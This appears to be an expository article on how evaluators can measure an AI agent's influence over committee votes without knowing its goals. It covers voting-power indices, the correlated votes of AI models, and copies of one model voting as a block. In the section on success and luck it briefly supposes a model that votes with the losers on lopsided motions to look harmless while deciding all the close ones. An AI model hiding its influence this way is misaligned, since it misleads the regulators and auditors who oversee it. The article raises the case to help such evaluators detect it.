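# Measuring an AI agent's influence over a shared decision when its goals are unknown

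## Influence, success and unknown goals

An agent has influence over a shared decision to the extent that the decision depends on what the agent does or wants. Theorists have measured this since the 1940s, mostly for voters in committees, parliaments and councils of states, and they usually call it power. Some AI systems now vote, draft proposals or argue alongside people or other AI systems in such bodies. Their influence is harder to measure because an outside evaluator, such as a regulator or an auditor, may have no reliable way to find out what goal a system pursues, if any. In that case, the evaluator can't use the obvious method of counting how often the system gets its way, but can still use several others.

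Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has put such a system on its board. The fund announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that SKAI, a neural network that runs on the Kazakh language model Alem LLM, had become an independent director with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulatory documents and the board's decisions since 2008. In January 2026 one of the fund's managing directors told a government briefing that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings with three to seven questions each, the news site BAQ.KZ reported in *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). SKAI had given an opinion on every question and, like the other members, had voted in favour on almost all of them.

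Judged by results, SKAI looks about as successful as a director can be, but its vote decided none of those near-unanimous divisions, because a majority would have passed the same motions without it. SKAI may still have had influence. If the other directors read its opinion before they voted, some of them might have voted differently without it. A list of votes can't show whether SKAI persuaded them or only approved what they had already decided.

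The asset-management arm of JPMorgan Chase has roughly the opposite arrangement, an AI system that holds no seat but may affect a great many votes. Large fund managers vote the shares they hold for clients, and many take advice on how to vote from specialist firms called proxy advisers. Saini (2026), in *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, reported for Reuters that, according to an internal memo, the division would stop using these firms' data and recommendations for American companies. It would instead rely on Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings. Erdoes (2026), who heads the division, confirmed the change in *Letter to Shareholders* and gave 1 April 2026 as the date of full implementation.

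It is less clear how much the tool decides. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* (2026) reports, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, that the plan is for AI to "assist with" the voting, and J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) leave most decisions to staff. Some of the guidelines fix the vote on a type of proposal in advance unless someone overrides them, which leaves the tool little room to affect the vote. Staff decide case by case on executive pay and mergers, and for American companies they now review only in-house research. Any influence Proxy IQ has presumably comes through what those staff read.

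### A committee of nine

An invented committee makes the calculations easier. It has nine seats and decides motions by simple majority with no abstentions, so five votes pass a motion. People hold eight seats and an AI model holds the ninth. In a variant, the same model holds three seats. Whether its three copies count as three voters or one depends on how they behave. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, treat several people who invariably act together as one voter. On that principle, copies that always agree would be a single voter with three votes. Copies given different instructions or different papers to read might well disagree.

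The game form of such a body is the set of rules that determine who may do what, in which order, and which outcome follows. In the committee, all members vote yes or no at the same time, and the motion either passes or fails. If the AI model also drafts the motions, the game form is different, even though the nine votes count as before. A game form does not include the members' preferences, which are their rankings of the possible outcomes.

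It can be hard to say what the game form of a real body is. Kazakhstan's financial regulator has stated that only a natural person may be a director under the law on joint-stock companies, as TASS reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. If the regulator is right, SKAI's vote may have no legal force, and SKAI could then affect decisions only through its opinions. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page still listed SKAI beside seven people in late August 2026.

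Once the members' preferences are added to the game form, one can look for an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each member, such that no member could get an outcome it likes better by changing only its own plan. A vote can be in equilibrium even when every member dislikes the outcome. If all nine members vote for a motion they dislike, no single member can stop it by switching sides, since eight yes votes remain. Theorists have ways to exclude such cases, but the votes in a unanimous record like SKAI's still need not match what any member wanted.

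### Success and luck

Success means getting the outcome one wants, whether or not one helped to bring it about. The textbook example of success without influence is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. From 1958 to 1972 the Council had six members. Luxembourg had one vote, the others had two or four each, and a measure needed twelve votes to pass. Because the other members' votes always added up to an even number and the threshold was also even, Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome. Six members can vote yes or no in 64 ways, and Felsenthal and Machover count how many of these put each member on the winning side. The count is 42 for France, which had four votes, and 32 for Luxembourg.

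A member with no influence still succeeds half the time when everyone votes at random. A success rate therefore mixes luck with influence, a point that Felsenthal and Machover credit to the political theorist Brian Barry. Lionel Penrose, the statistician who started the field in 1946, had already removed this luck with a formula based on how often a member is decisive, meaning that changing its vote would change the outcome.

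His correction works because random voting makes luck the same for everybody. In an actual committee, luck depends on how much the other members agree with you. Suppose the committee of nine votes on 100 motions. On 90 of them, at least five of the eight people vote the same way, so the AI member cannot change the result. On the other 10, the people split four to four and the AI member's vote decides the result. If it always votes for what it wants, its influence through voting is 10 motions in 100, whatever its goal is. But its success depends on its goal. A model that shares the majority's views gets the result it wants on all 100 motions. One that disagrees with the majority on each of the 90 gets it on 10, and one whose views are unrelated to the majority's can expect to get it on about 55. An evaluator who saw only those scores would rank the three models very differently, even though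 they have equal influence.

The evaluator can't calculate those scores without knowing what the agent wanted. Counting how often the outcome matched the agent's vote is not a reliable substitute, because the agent can vote against its own goals. A model that predicts the majority and votes with it will match the outcome nearly every time, whether or not it likes the result, and will have changed nothing on the 90 lopsided motions. A model with a reason to look harmless could vote with the losers on all 90 and for its own goal on the 10 close ones. It would score only 10 percent, even though it decided all 10 close motions.

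A model can also have influence without success. Suppose it argues for a motion so clumsily that two people who would have voted yes vote no, and the motion fails by one vote. The decision depended heavily on the model, but the outcome was the opposite of what it argued for.

### Influence and a share of the prize

The word "power" has a further ambiguity that has caused a good deal of trouble in the study of voting. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, separate two notions that earlier writers tended to conflate. I-power, with "I" for influence, is a voter's ability to affect whether a bill passes. P-power, with "P" for prize, is the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that goes to the winning side.

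I-power is at stake when, for example, the committee of nine votes on a safety rule for a factory. The rule, once passed, applies to everyone, including those who voted against it, so each member can simply vote on the merits. P-power is at stake if the committee instead has 900,000 dollars and any five members may vote to divide the money among themselves. Members will bargain over who joins the five and on what terms, and since the voting rule treats all nine alike, each might expect 100,000 dollars on average. P-power needs binding agreements, and Felsenthal and Machover point out that it makes no sense under a secret ballot, where nobody can check who has earned a share. They also hold that P-power is always relative, a fraction of the whole, whereas I-power has an absolute size. On their reading, the Shapley-Shubik index, the best-known measure from game theory, estimates P-power, and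 Penrose's measure, which John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, captures I-power.

The choice between I-power and expected share matters more for an AI member whose goal is unknown than for a human one. Calculating an expected share assumes that the member wants the prize and will bargain for it, but a language model on the committee may have no use for 100,000 dollars. I-power needs no such assumption because it is calculated from the voting rule, which contains no information about payoffs. Expected share would be the right measure where AI agents negotiate over a fixed budget for clients, because the clients' instructions supply the goal.

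I-power is too narrow in one way, though. Felsenthal and Machover assume that each voter judges a bill on its merits and ignores what the others will do, so I-power leaves out the influence an AI member has by writing the first draft or persuading two colleagues. "Influence" in the broad sense has to include these routes, and for Proxy IQ they are the only ones.

### What the rule gives and what the members add

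Even for votes alone, measured influence depends on how much the evaluator takes into account. Felsenthal and Machover define a priori voting power as the potential influence that the voting rule gives a voter. Actual voting power also depends on who the other members are and what they want.

They illustrate the a priori kind with a thought experiment. A council is about to vote on a resolution, and you will gain a million pounds if it passes and lose a million if it fails. You know the council's voting rule but nothing about its members, and one of them offers to sell you his vote. In the committee of nine, the most you should pay is about 273,000 pounds, because the bought vote tips the result only if the other eight split four to four, which happens about 27 percent of the time if each votes by tossing a fair coin. You don't need to know what the seller wanted, and the price would be the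 same for any of the nine seats.

Knowing how the members tend to vote changes the estimate of the AI member's influence. In the example of the 100 motions, the AI member settled 10 percent, well under the 27 percent expected if the people had voted at random, because they agreed with one another more often than random voters would. Under the same voting rule, the AI member would settle every motion if the eight people belonged to two factions of four that always opposed each other, and none if five of them always voted together. Some political scientists conclude that measures that ignore preferences are useless. The dispute is about how to model members who act strategically.

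Someone deciding whether to give an AI model a seat on a committee whose membership will change has good reason to look at the a priori figure, but finding out how far last year's decisions depended on the model requires the actual figure. Most evaluators also know more than a priori measures take into account. An evaluator with no idea of the AI model's goal may know the eight people very well, and can use that knowledge while leaving the model's goal open.

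### Who does not know the goal

Sometimes only the evaluator doesn't know the agent's goal. The eight people may have worked with the model for a year and learned that it opposes every motion to raise spending. They stop proposing such motions because they expect a close vote. The model has then changed what the committee decides without casting a decisive vote, and an evaluator who looks only at votes will miss this influence.

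If the eight people do not know the model's goal either, their ignorance affects how much influence it has. They cannot adjust to the model in advance. They may discount its arguments for fear that it has an agenda, or trust it more than they would if they knew its goal. Telling them the goal could raise or lower the model's influence even if its behavior did not change. Any calculation about members who act strategically therefore has to state what those members believe about the AI member, rather than substitute the evaluator's own uncertainty.

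The model may also have no goal. Suppose it votes yes on a motion, then no on the same motion when someone reorders the paragraphs. It makes little sense to ask whether such a model got what it wanted, but we can still ask how far the outcome depends on its vote, which settles every four-four split. There is no reason to expect the committee's decisions to drift in a particular direction over time. The concern is instead that close decisions are arbitrary, which is a real problem but a different one from a member with a hidden agenda slowly gaining control of the committee. An evaluator who can run the model can look for the difference by giving it the same motion many times in varied wording. A short voting record alone is rarely enough to tell an erratic member from one with a complicated goal.

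### Measuring without the goal

One of four ways to proceed is to average over the goals the agent might have. The coin tosses in the thought experiment do this in the crudest form, for all members at once, and the calculation then needs only the game form. The weakness is the choice of probabilities, since real goals may not be distributed like coin tosses.

An evaluator who distrusts such probabilities can instead list the outcomes the agent could bring about. The evaluator holds the eight people's votes fixed and checks which outcomes the AI member can reach by changing its own vote. If the people split four-four, it can reach both outcomes, and with any other split it can reach only one. The list is the same whatever goal the model has, but it doesn't show which outcome the model would choose.

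An evaluator with access to the system can also assign it a goal. This is like buying the seat in the thought experiment, except that the evaluator gets the agent's drafting and arguing as well as its vote. Suppose the evaluator runs 200 trial sessions on one motion, telling the model to get the motion passed in a randomly chosen 100 and defeated in the other 100. If the motion passes in 62 of the first group and 40 of the second, the assigned goal moved the pass rate by an estimated 22 percentage points, subject to sampling error. This doesn't show whether the model would work as hard, or as openly, for a goal of its own.

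An evaluator who can neither run the system nor experiment on the decision-making body must infer influence from records of past decisions. Unlike calculations or trial sessions, these records come from the real body with its real members. However, they need variation, such as meetings the agent missed, motions on which it took a different position from the other members, or colleagues who changed their minds after reading what it wrote. SKAI's first six meetings offer very little variation because nearly everyone voted yes on nearly every motion.

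## Calculating influence from the voting rule

The simplest way to estimate an agent's influence is to go through every way the other members could vote and count how often the agent's vote would settle the result. This requires only the voting rule, with no past decisions or access to the agent. The method covers any rule that turns yes and no votes into a single yes or no. Felsenthal and Machover add three conditions to exclude absurd rules: a unanimous yes passes the motion, a unanimous no defeats it, and a member who switches from no to yes never causes a motion to fail.

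### Counting decisive votes

The evaluator first lists the members, the number of votes each one has, and the quota, which is the number of yes votes a motion needs. The next step is to set the agent aside and go through the possible votes of the others. With n members there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. The agent is decisive in a combination if the motion would pass with its yes and fail with its no. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure, written ψ (psi), is the share of combinations in which this happens:

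$$\psi_i = \frac{\text{combinations in which member } i \text{ is decisive}}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

Giving every combination the same weight amounts to assuming that each of the other members tosses a fair coin, independently of the rest.

In the committee of nine, the AI member is decisive when exactly four of the eight people vote yes. This happens in 70 of the 256 possible combinations of their votes, so ψ is 70/256, or 0.273.

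If members have different numbers of votes, the evaluator has to track vote totals. In the six-member Council of Ministers of 1958, France had 4 votes, the other members had 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the quota was 12. France was decisive when the others' yes votes came to 8, 9, 10 or 11. Leaving out Luxembourg's single vote, the other four countries could reach 8 in three ways and 10 in two. Luxembourg could vote either way in each case, so France was decisive in 10 of the 32 combinations, and ψ is 0.3125.

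For larger bodies, a computer can use the same shortcut, which is called dynamic programming. The program keeps a table of how many combinations produce each total and updates it as it adds each member. Listing every combination is practical for a couple of dozen members. With 60 members there are more than 10¹⁷ combinations, but if the members hold 1,000 votes between them, the table has 1,001 entries. For rules too complicated to reduce to totals, the evaluator can estimate influence from a random sample of combinations. With a sample of 10,000, an estimate near 0.273 has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

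The count requires no assumption about how the AI member votes. The coin tosses represent the eight people's votes, so an evaluator who knows those people can use better probabilities. If each of the eight independently votes yes with probability 0.8, they split four to four 4.6 percent of the time. If four of them vote yes with probability 0.9 and the other four with probability 0.1, again independently, they split four to four 52 percent of the time.

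It can also matter whether the agent could block a motion or push one through. The sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures for these in 1971, and Felsenthal and Machover show how they combine into ψ. Under simple majority the two are equal. Suppose the committee of nine needs seven votes to pass a motion. Of the 512 ways the members can vote, 46 pass the motion. In 28 of those 46, the AI member voted yes and could have stopped the motion by voting no, so it could have blocked 61 percent of the motions that pass. It could have passed only 28 of the 466 that fail, or 6 percent, by changing its vote to yes. The overall ψ of 0.109 combines these two powers, so a regulator worried about an AI member that obstructs decisions should look at the 61 percent, and one worried about an AI member that forces through something harmful should look at the 6 percent.

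Published tables often give the Banzhaf index, which divides each member's ψ by the sum for all members so the shares add up to one. Felsenthal and Machover warn against using these shares to compare different rules. Ireland's share rose in 1986, when Spain and Portugal joined what is now the European Union, even though every existing member's ψ fell. An evaluator comparing two committee designs therefore needs ψ itself.

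### From decisiveness to success

Under random voting, ψ also determines how often a member gets its way. Either the member is decisive, and the result follows its vote, or the others have already settled the result, and its own coin toss matches that result half the time. The success rate r is therefore

$$r = \psi + \frac{1-\psi}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\psi}{2}$$

For the committee of nine, that gives 0.637. Penrose's correction for luck is the same formula turned round, ψ = 2r − 1.

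The formula holds only if the member's own vote is a fair coin toss, independent of the others' votes. The figure of 0.637 also depends on the other eight voting by fair, independent coin tosses. Of the three models in the earlier 100-motion example, only the one whose views were unrelated to the majority's fits the formula. Its influence is 10 percent and its expected success rate is 55 percent.

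The error can be large when the formula doesn't hold. Suppose all nine members vote yes with probability 0.8, independently. The AI member is decisive 4.6 percent of the time, so the formula gives a success rate of 52 percent. The real rate is 80 percent, because most members vote yes on most motions. An evaluator who observed that rate and applied Penrose's correction would put the AI member's influence at 60 percent, about thirteen times its actual value.

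### The Shapley-Shubik index

The Shapley-Shubik index counts orderings of the members instead of combinations of votes. Imagine that the members join the yes side one at a time, in random order. The index, written φ (phi), is the probability that a given member is the one whose arrival brings the total up to the quota:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

The sum covers every group S of other members that loses without member i and wins with it, and |S| is the number of members in S. In the committee of nine, whoever comes fifth reaches the quota, so each member's index is 1/9, or 0.111.

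The mathematician Philip Straffin showed in the 1970s that both measures are probabilities of being decisive, under different assumptions about how members vote. Suppose each member has a probability of voting yes, called a lean. If each lean is drawn independently from a distribution that averages one half, a member's probability of being decisive is ψ. This holds even if members have strong leans, as long as the evaluator has no idea which way each one leans and learning one member's lean would not help predict another's.

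If instead all members share a single lean, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a member's probability of being decisive is φ. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel credit this result to the game theorist Guillermo Owen in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (2004). In the committee, the AI member is decisive with probability 0.273 when the shared lean is 0.5, 0.232 when it is 0.6, 0.046 at 0.8 and 0.005 at 0.9. The average over all leans is exactly 1/9.

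A change of rule can affect the two measures very differently. If the committee required unanimity, ψ would fall from 0.273 to 1/256, because eight members voting by independent coin flips almost never all vote yes. The Shapley-Shubik index would stay at 1/9, because it assumes a shared lean that may be close to 1, which would make eight yes votes likely.

A shared lean is a crude model of agreement because it allows for no factions. Serguei Kaniovski makes this criticism in *Straffin meets Condorcet* and works with correlations between pairs of members instead. One can also obtain the index without averaging over leans. Kurz and Napel show in *The roll-call interpretation of the Shapley value with dependent cooperation* that if members announce their votes one after another in random order, each with the same fixed probability of voting yes, then φ is a member's probability of casting the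 vote that settles the result. This holds for any such fixed probability, including one half. But settling a roll call is a weaker kind of influence than being decisive. If the first five members all vote yes, the fifth settles the result, but a no from the fifth might only have left the decision to the sixth.

### Copies that vote together

In the variant where the AI model holds three of the nine seats and six people have one vote each, the model's copies form a block if they always vote alike. The block is decisive when two, three or four of the six people vote yes. That covers 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 of the 64 combinations, so the block's ψ is 0.781.

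The people lose influence. A person is decisive when exactly four of the other votes are yes. This happens when the block and only one of the other five people vote yes, or when the block votes no and four of the five vote yes. Each case can occur in five ways, so a person is decisive in 10 of the 64 combinations, or 0.156, down from 0.273. Under random voting, the block would be on the winning side 89 percent of the time and each person 58 percent.

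For the Shapley-Shubik index, the block and the six people line up in random order. The block's votes complete the quota if two, three or four people come before it, which is three of its seven possible positions, so its index is 3/7. Three separate seats would have a combined index of 3/9. The same calculations for other numbers of seats give this table.

| Seats the model holds | Share of votes | ψ of the block | ψ of each person | φ of the block |
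|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.547 | 0.234 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.781 | 0.156 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 56% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With four seats the model is still a minority, but it decides nearly every motion if the five people vote independently.

Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding up the ψ of separate seats. The values are probabilities of events that overlap, since two members can both be decisive on the same motion, so their sum has no clear meaning. The total of 0.820 for three separate seats therefore doesn't show that the copies lose influence by voting together. In the 1958 Council, the separate values for France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, but as a block the three would have had 0.75.

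An evaluator who examines the seats one at a time will make a worse mistake, because anything that changes one copy's vote, such as an update to the model, changes the votes of all three copies. Suppose the evaluator holds the other eight votes fixed and asks whether changing one copy's vote would change the result. Since the other two copies always vote together, the probability that it would is 15/64, or 0.234. That is lower than the probability for an independent member of the ordinary committee, which would wrongly suggest that the copies are nothing to worry about.

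People can respond by forming blocks too. If the six people form two blocks of three, and each block casts all its votes the way its majority wants, the committee has three equal blocks and the model's ψ falls from 0.781 to 0.5. Each person is decisive within their block half the time, and the block is decisive half the time, so each person's ψ rises from 0.156 to 0.25. That is still less than the 0.273 that all nine members have when nobody forms a block. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) describes the general problem that each group gains by combining, but everyone may end up with less influence as a result. Copies of one model can vote as a block without any agreement, whereas people have to negotiate one and keep to it.

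### Influence and effect

When votes are correlated, "how much does the result depend on this member?" has more than one answer. Häggström and his co-authors separate two of them. A member's influence, in their technical sense, is the probability that it is decisive. Its effect is the difference between how often motions pass when it votes yes and how often they pass when it votes no:

$$\text{effect}_i = P(\text{pass} \mid i \text{ votes yes}) - P(\text{pass} \mid i \text{ votes no})$$

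If all votes are independent, a member's influence and effect are equal. If votes are correlated, the two can be as far apart as possible. For example, three or more members might decide by majority and always vote the same way, sometimes all yes and sometimes all no. Every member's influence is then 0 because no single vote can change the result, but every member's effect is 1 because the result always matches their vote.

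The three models in the example of 100 motions each had an influence of 10 percent, but their effects differed widely if each voted yes on half the lopsided motions and half the close ones. The model that shared the majority's views had an effect of 1. The model with unrelated views had an expected effect of 0.10, the same as its influence. The model that always opposed the majority had an effect of −0.80, because motions passed far more often when it voted no.

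A large effect may or may not reflect real influence. Häggström and colleagues describe a voter with no power under the rule who always backs whoever leads in the opinion polls. This voter's effect is large, but nobody would call the voter influential. A committee observer who has no vote but usually persuades the members may have an equally large effect, and most people would call that observer influential. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases because it measures only how closely the member's position and the result go together.

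For the block of three copies, the effect is the better measure of influence. Motions pass 57 times in 64 when a given copy votes yes and 7 times in 64 when it votes no. The difference, 0.781, is the influence of the model as a whole. The figure is accurate here because the six people vote independently of the model. If they had read the model's opinion first, or if they and the model had read the same briefing paper, the effect would mix the model's voting power with persuasion or coincidence.

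The effect also can't be calculated for a member who always votes the same way, as SKAI nearly did in its first six meetings.

In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote among many voters is almost certain to pick the better of two options if they vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Häggström and colleagues introduced the effect to extend this theorem. They prove that under weighted majority rules, the voters need not be independent as long as each voter's effect is small. A committee of identical copies fails that condition badly, and is right exactly as often as one copy.

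### How alike AI models vote

The block calculation assumes that copies always agree, and they nearly do in tests where every copy gets the same question. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged every item several times, with a setting that makes its answers vary at random. Li and Hai assume that each vote depends on which side of a cutoff a hidden score falls, and estimate how strongly these scores are correlated. Between repeated votes of the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Taking the majority of three votes from one model barely improved on a single vote.

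Correlations between repeated answers from one model vary more in other measurements. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations from 0.53 to 0.97. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 when models graded answers, so ten ratings by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

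The model with three seats may not cast the same vote in each. Suppose each copy usually follows a common answer and otherwise tosses a coin. If the correlation between the copies' votes is 0.97, switching the common answer from no to yes raises the chance that a motion passes by 77 percentage points, compared with 78 under perfect agreement. If the correlation is 0.53, the increase is 58 points. That is still about twice the influence of a single independent seat, so it would be unsafe to treat the copies as separate members just because they occasionally disagree.

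Seats held by models from different companies are not independent either. Li and Hai estimate average hidden correlations of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones for pairs of openly available models from different families. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. The majority vote of the 15 models in that study was right on 84.3 percent of questions,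 while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ̄ (a different quantity from the Shapley-Shubik φ), the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. Kohli puts the figure for human annotators on the same items at 5.79. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors would not help much, since the formula levels off at about 2.6 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) also found 2.6 effective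 votes for a panel of 21 model and prompt configurations that checked product data, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

These numbers describe how much information a panel provides. They don't mean that two of the nine judges hold all the influence, and they can't replace n in the formula for ψ. Applying Li and Hai's hidden scores to the committee of nine shows how correlation affects influence. If all nine seats belong to models from different families, and each votes yes half the time overall, each is decisive with probability 0.273 when there is no correlation. With a hidden correlation of 0.5, the probability is exactly 1/9, the Shapley-Shubik value, because at that correlation the hidden scores are mathematically equivalent to a shared lean that is equally likely to take any value. At 0.6, close to what Li and Hai measured, it is about 0.09. The Shapley-Shubik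 index may therefore be more accurate than the coin-toss figure for a committee of different AI models, even though Felsenthal and Machover read it as an estimate of P-power.

There are reasons to be careful with this comparison. The tests used questions with known answers, but committees often vote on motions with no agreed right answer. Counting only correlated errors also leaves out the agreement that arises when several models are correct. All the models received the same material, which the members of a real committee may not. The models in Kohli's panel, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the best models of late 2026, though Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect better models to be more independent.

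Human members are correlated too, but apparently less than AI models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different developers on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

### The objection to coin tosses

Political scientists had already raised the problem of correlated votes in elections. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model against real elections. If n voters toss fair coins, the typical margin, as a percentage of votes cast, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The probability that one vote is decisive falls at the same rate, so with a hundred times as many voters, each would have a tenth of the influence.

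They first looked at American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, state by state, and fitted the margin as a power of the number of voters, n. The best fit was a power of −0.16, whereas the coin-toss model predicts −0.5. Elections to the US House and Senate, state legislatures and European national parliaments showed a similar pattern, with a power of roughly −0.1 overall. Large electorates are therefore only slightly more likely than small ones to have close results. With a power of −0.1, having a hundred times as many voters leaves each voter with about one sixty-third of the influence.

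The discrepancy affects how a constitution should allocate votes among states. Under the coin-toss model, giving each state votes in proportion to its population favors voters in large states, so Penrose's followers have recommended weights proportional to the square root of population. By Gelman and colleagues' figures, weights proportional to population are basically fair.

They attribute this to voters responding to the same events. A recession or a scandal moves opinion across a whole country, so a large state does not behave like a sum of many independent small ones. They checked this by removing the shared movements. For each presidential election, they shifted the results so that the national vote was even, then shuffled the congressional districts at random and assembled artificial states from them. In these states, the best-fitting power was −0.494, almost exactly the value expected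 if votes were coin tosses.

The simulation is strong evidence that shared swings cause the failure. Its exponents come from electorates of thousands or millions, though, so they are little guide to how nine directors behave. The cause still applies to a committee, since members who read the same papers, or run on similar models, will split evenly less often than coin flips would.

In a laboratory study called *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, participants held blocks of votes and bargained in online chat rooms, mainly by trading support. Two standard indices reflected the power they achieved better than their shares of the votes did. This is evidence about bargaining between people who know what they want. The study doesn't show how often real votes are close, so it isn't the direct rebuttal its title suggests.

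Felsenthal and Machover reply to this kind of criticism that an a priori measure is meant to assess a rule, not to predict votes. When European governments gave the four largest member states ten votes each in 1995, they gave those countries equal standing under the rule but did not make them equally persuasive or equally likely to be in the majority, much as equality before the law does not give people equal success in court. Felsenthal and Machover add that the a priori figure is a useful baseline for judging how much real preferences and alliances affect influence.

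Felsenthal and Machover's reply is convincing as a defense of comparing rules. It is less convincing where they also recommend the coin-toss figure as the best available estimate of long-run influence when future preferences are unknown. An evaluator who doesn't know what the members will want can still expect their votes to be correlated. More than one model is also consistent with that ignorance. Felsenthal and Machover give the same probability to each of the 512 ways the committee of nine could vote, which puts the AI member's influence at 0.273. The shared-lean model gives the same probability to each possible number of yes votes, from none to nine, which puts it at 0.111. Both look like neutral starting points. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx write in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (2002) that power indexes may look like mathematical definitions but ultimately depend on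 statistical models of voting.

Comparisons between designs can be reliable even when the absolute figures are not. If the people vote by fair coin toss, giving the model three seats instead of one raises its influence from 27 to 78 percent. If they all vote yes with probability 0.8, its influence rises from 5 to 34 percent. If they belong to two evenly matched camps that vote yes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it rises from 52 to 96 percent. A regulator choosing between one seat and three would conclude from any of these calculations that three seats give the model more influence.

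## Counting the outcomes an agent can bring about

So far the committee of nine has only voted yes or no. A body that appoints a director or sets a budget has more than two possible outcomes, and it may choose one in several steps. For example, one member may draw up the options before everyone votes on them. In such cases an evaluator needs to know which outcomes the agent could bring about, as well as how often its vote matters.

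Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, call the set of outcomes an agent can reach, with the other members' reported preferences held fixed, its menu. In a yes-or-no vote the menu has two outcomes if the agent is decisive and one if it isn't, so its expected size is

$$E[\text{menu size}] = 1 + P(\text{decisive})$$

If the people vote by fair coin toss, the expected menu size, meaning the average number of outcomes the agent can bring about, is 1.273 for the AI member of the committee and 1.781 for the model with three seats. Basteck and Lojkine show that if the agent's preferences are random, its expected menu size equals the number of possible outcomes times its chance of getting its first choice. For the committee member, that is 2 outcomes times 0.637, the success rate from Penrose's formula.

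With two outcomes, the menu only restates ψ, but it becomes more useful when there are more. Suppose each committee member names a budget and the committee adopts the median, which is the fifth highest of the nine figures. If the eight people name 100,000 dollars, 200,000 and so on up to 800,000, the AI can bring about any budget from 400,000 to 500,000, but no other. If the AI had three seats and the six people named 100,000, 200,000 and so on up to 600,000, it could bring about any budget from 200,000 to 500,000.

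### Why the rule has to be strategy-proof

Basteck and Lojkine apply menus only to strategy-proof rules, under which no member can get an outcome it prefers by misreporting its preferences. The median rule is strategy-proof if every member has an ideal budget and likes budgets less the further they are from it in either direction. A member whose ideal is 450,000 gets that budget by reporting it. A member whose ideal is 700,000 gets 500,000, the best budget on its menu, and couldn't do better by reporting a million. Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when a truthful report always gets the member the best outcome on its menu. A member can therefore get that outcome without knowing what is on the menu.

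Many ordinary voting rules don't work like this. Suppose the committee has to choose site A, B or C for a factory. Each member votes for one site, the site with the most votes wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. Suppose the eight people always split four to four between two of the sites, and each pair of sites is equally likely. The AI member can always choose which of those two sites wins, so it is decisive every time and its menu always has two outcomes.

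Suppose the agent prefers A, then B, then C, and has to vote before it sees the other votes. Its best vote is A. Two-thirds of the time, A is one of the leading sites and wins. The rest of the time, the people have split between B and C, so a vote for A doesn't break the tie and the coin picks C in half of those cases. An agent that could see the split would vote for B in that case and never end up with C.

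Sher (2018), in *Freedom and Voting Power*, argues that decisiveness can overstate a voter's control. His extreme example is an election with two voters, Ann and Bob, in which candidate 2 wins if they vote alike and candidate 1 wins if they don't. Bob chooses his vote by tossing a coin. Ann is decisive with probability 1, because changing her vote always changes the winner, yet each candidate has a 50 percent chance of winning however she votes.

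Nobody would run a real election that way, but Sher's point also applies to ordinary ones. He treats each possible vote as a lottery over outcomes and compares the lotteries a voter can choose from. In the committee's yes-or-no votes, the two lotteries differ by the AI member's effect, which equals ψ when votes are independent, so decisiveness measures control correctly there. With three or more candidates, it is only an upper bound on control. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a rule that involves no chance, allows three or more possible winners and is strategy-proof for every possible ranking must make one voter a dictator. Sher uses their theorem to show that for nearly any other rule with several candidates, decisiveness overstates at least one voter's control.

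Basteck and Lojkine, who cite a 2025 version of Sher's argument, avoid the problem by leaving such rules out. The remaining rules include yes-or-no votes, budgets like the one above and some procedures for allocating goods, but not most of the ways committees choose among several candidates.

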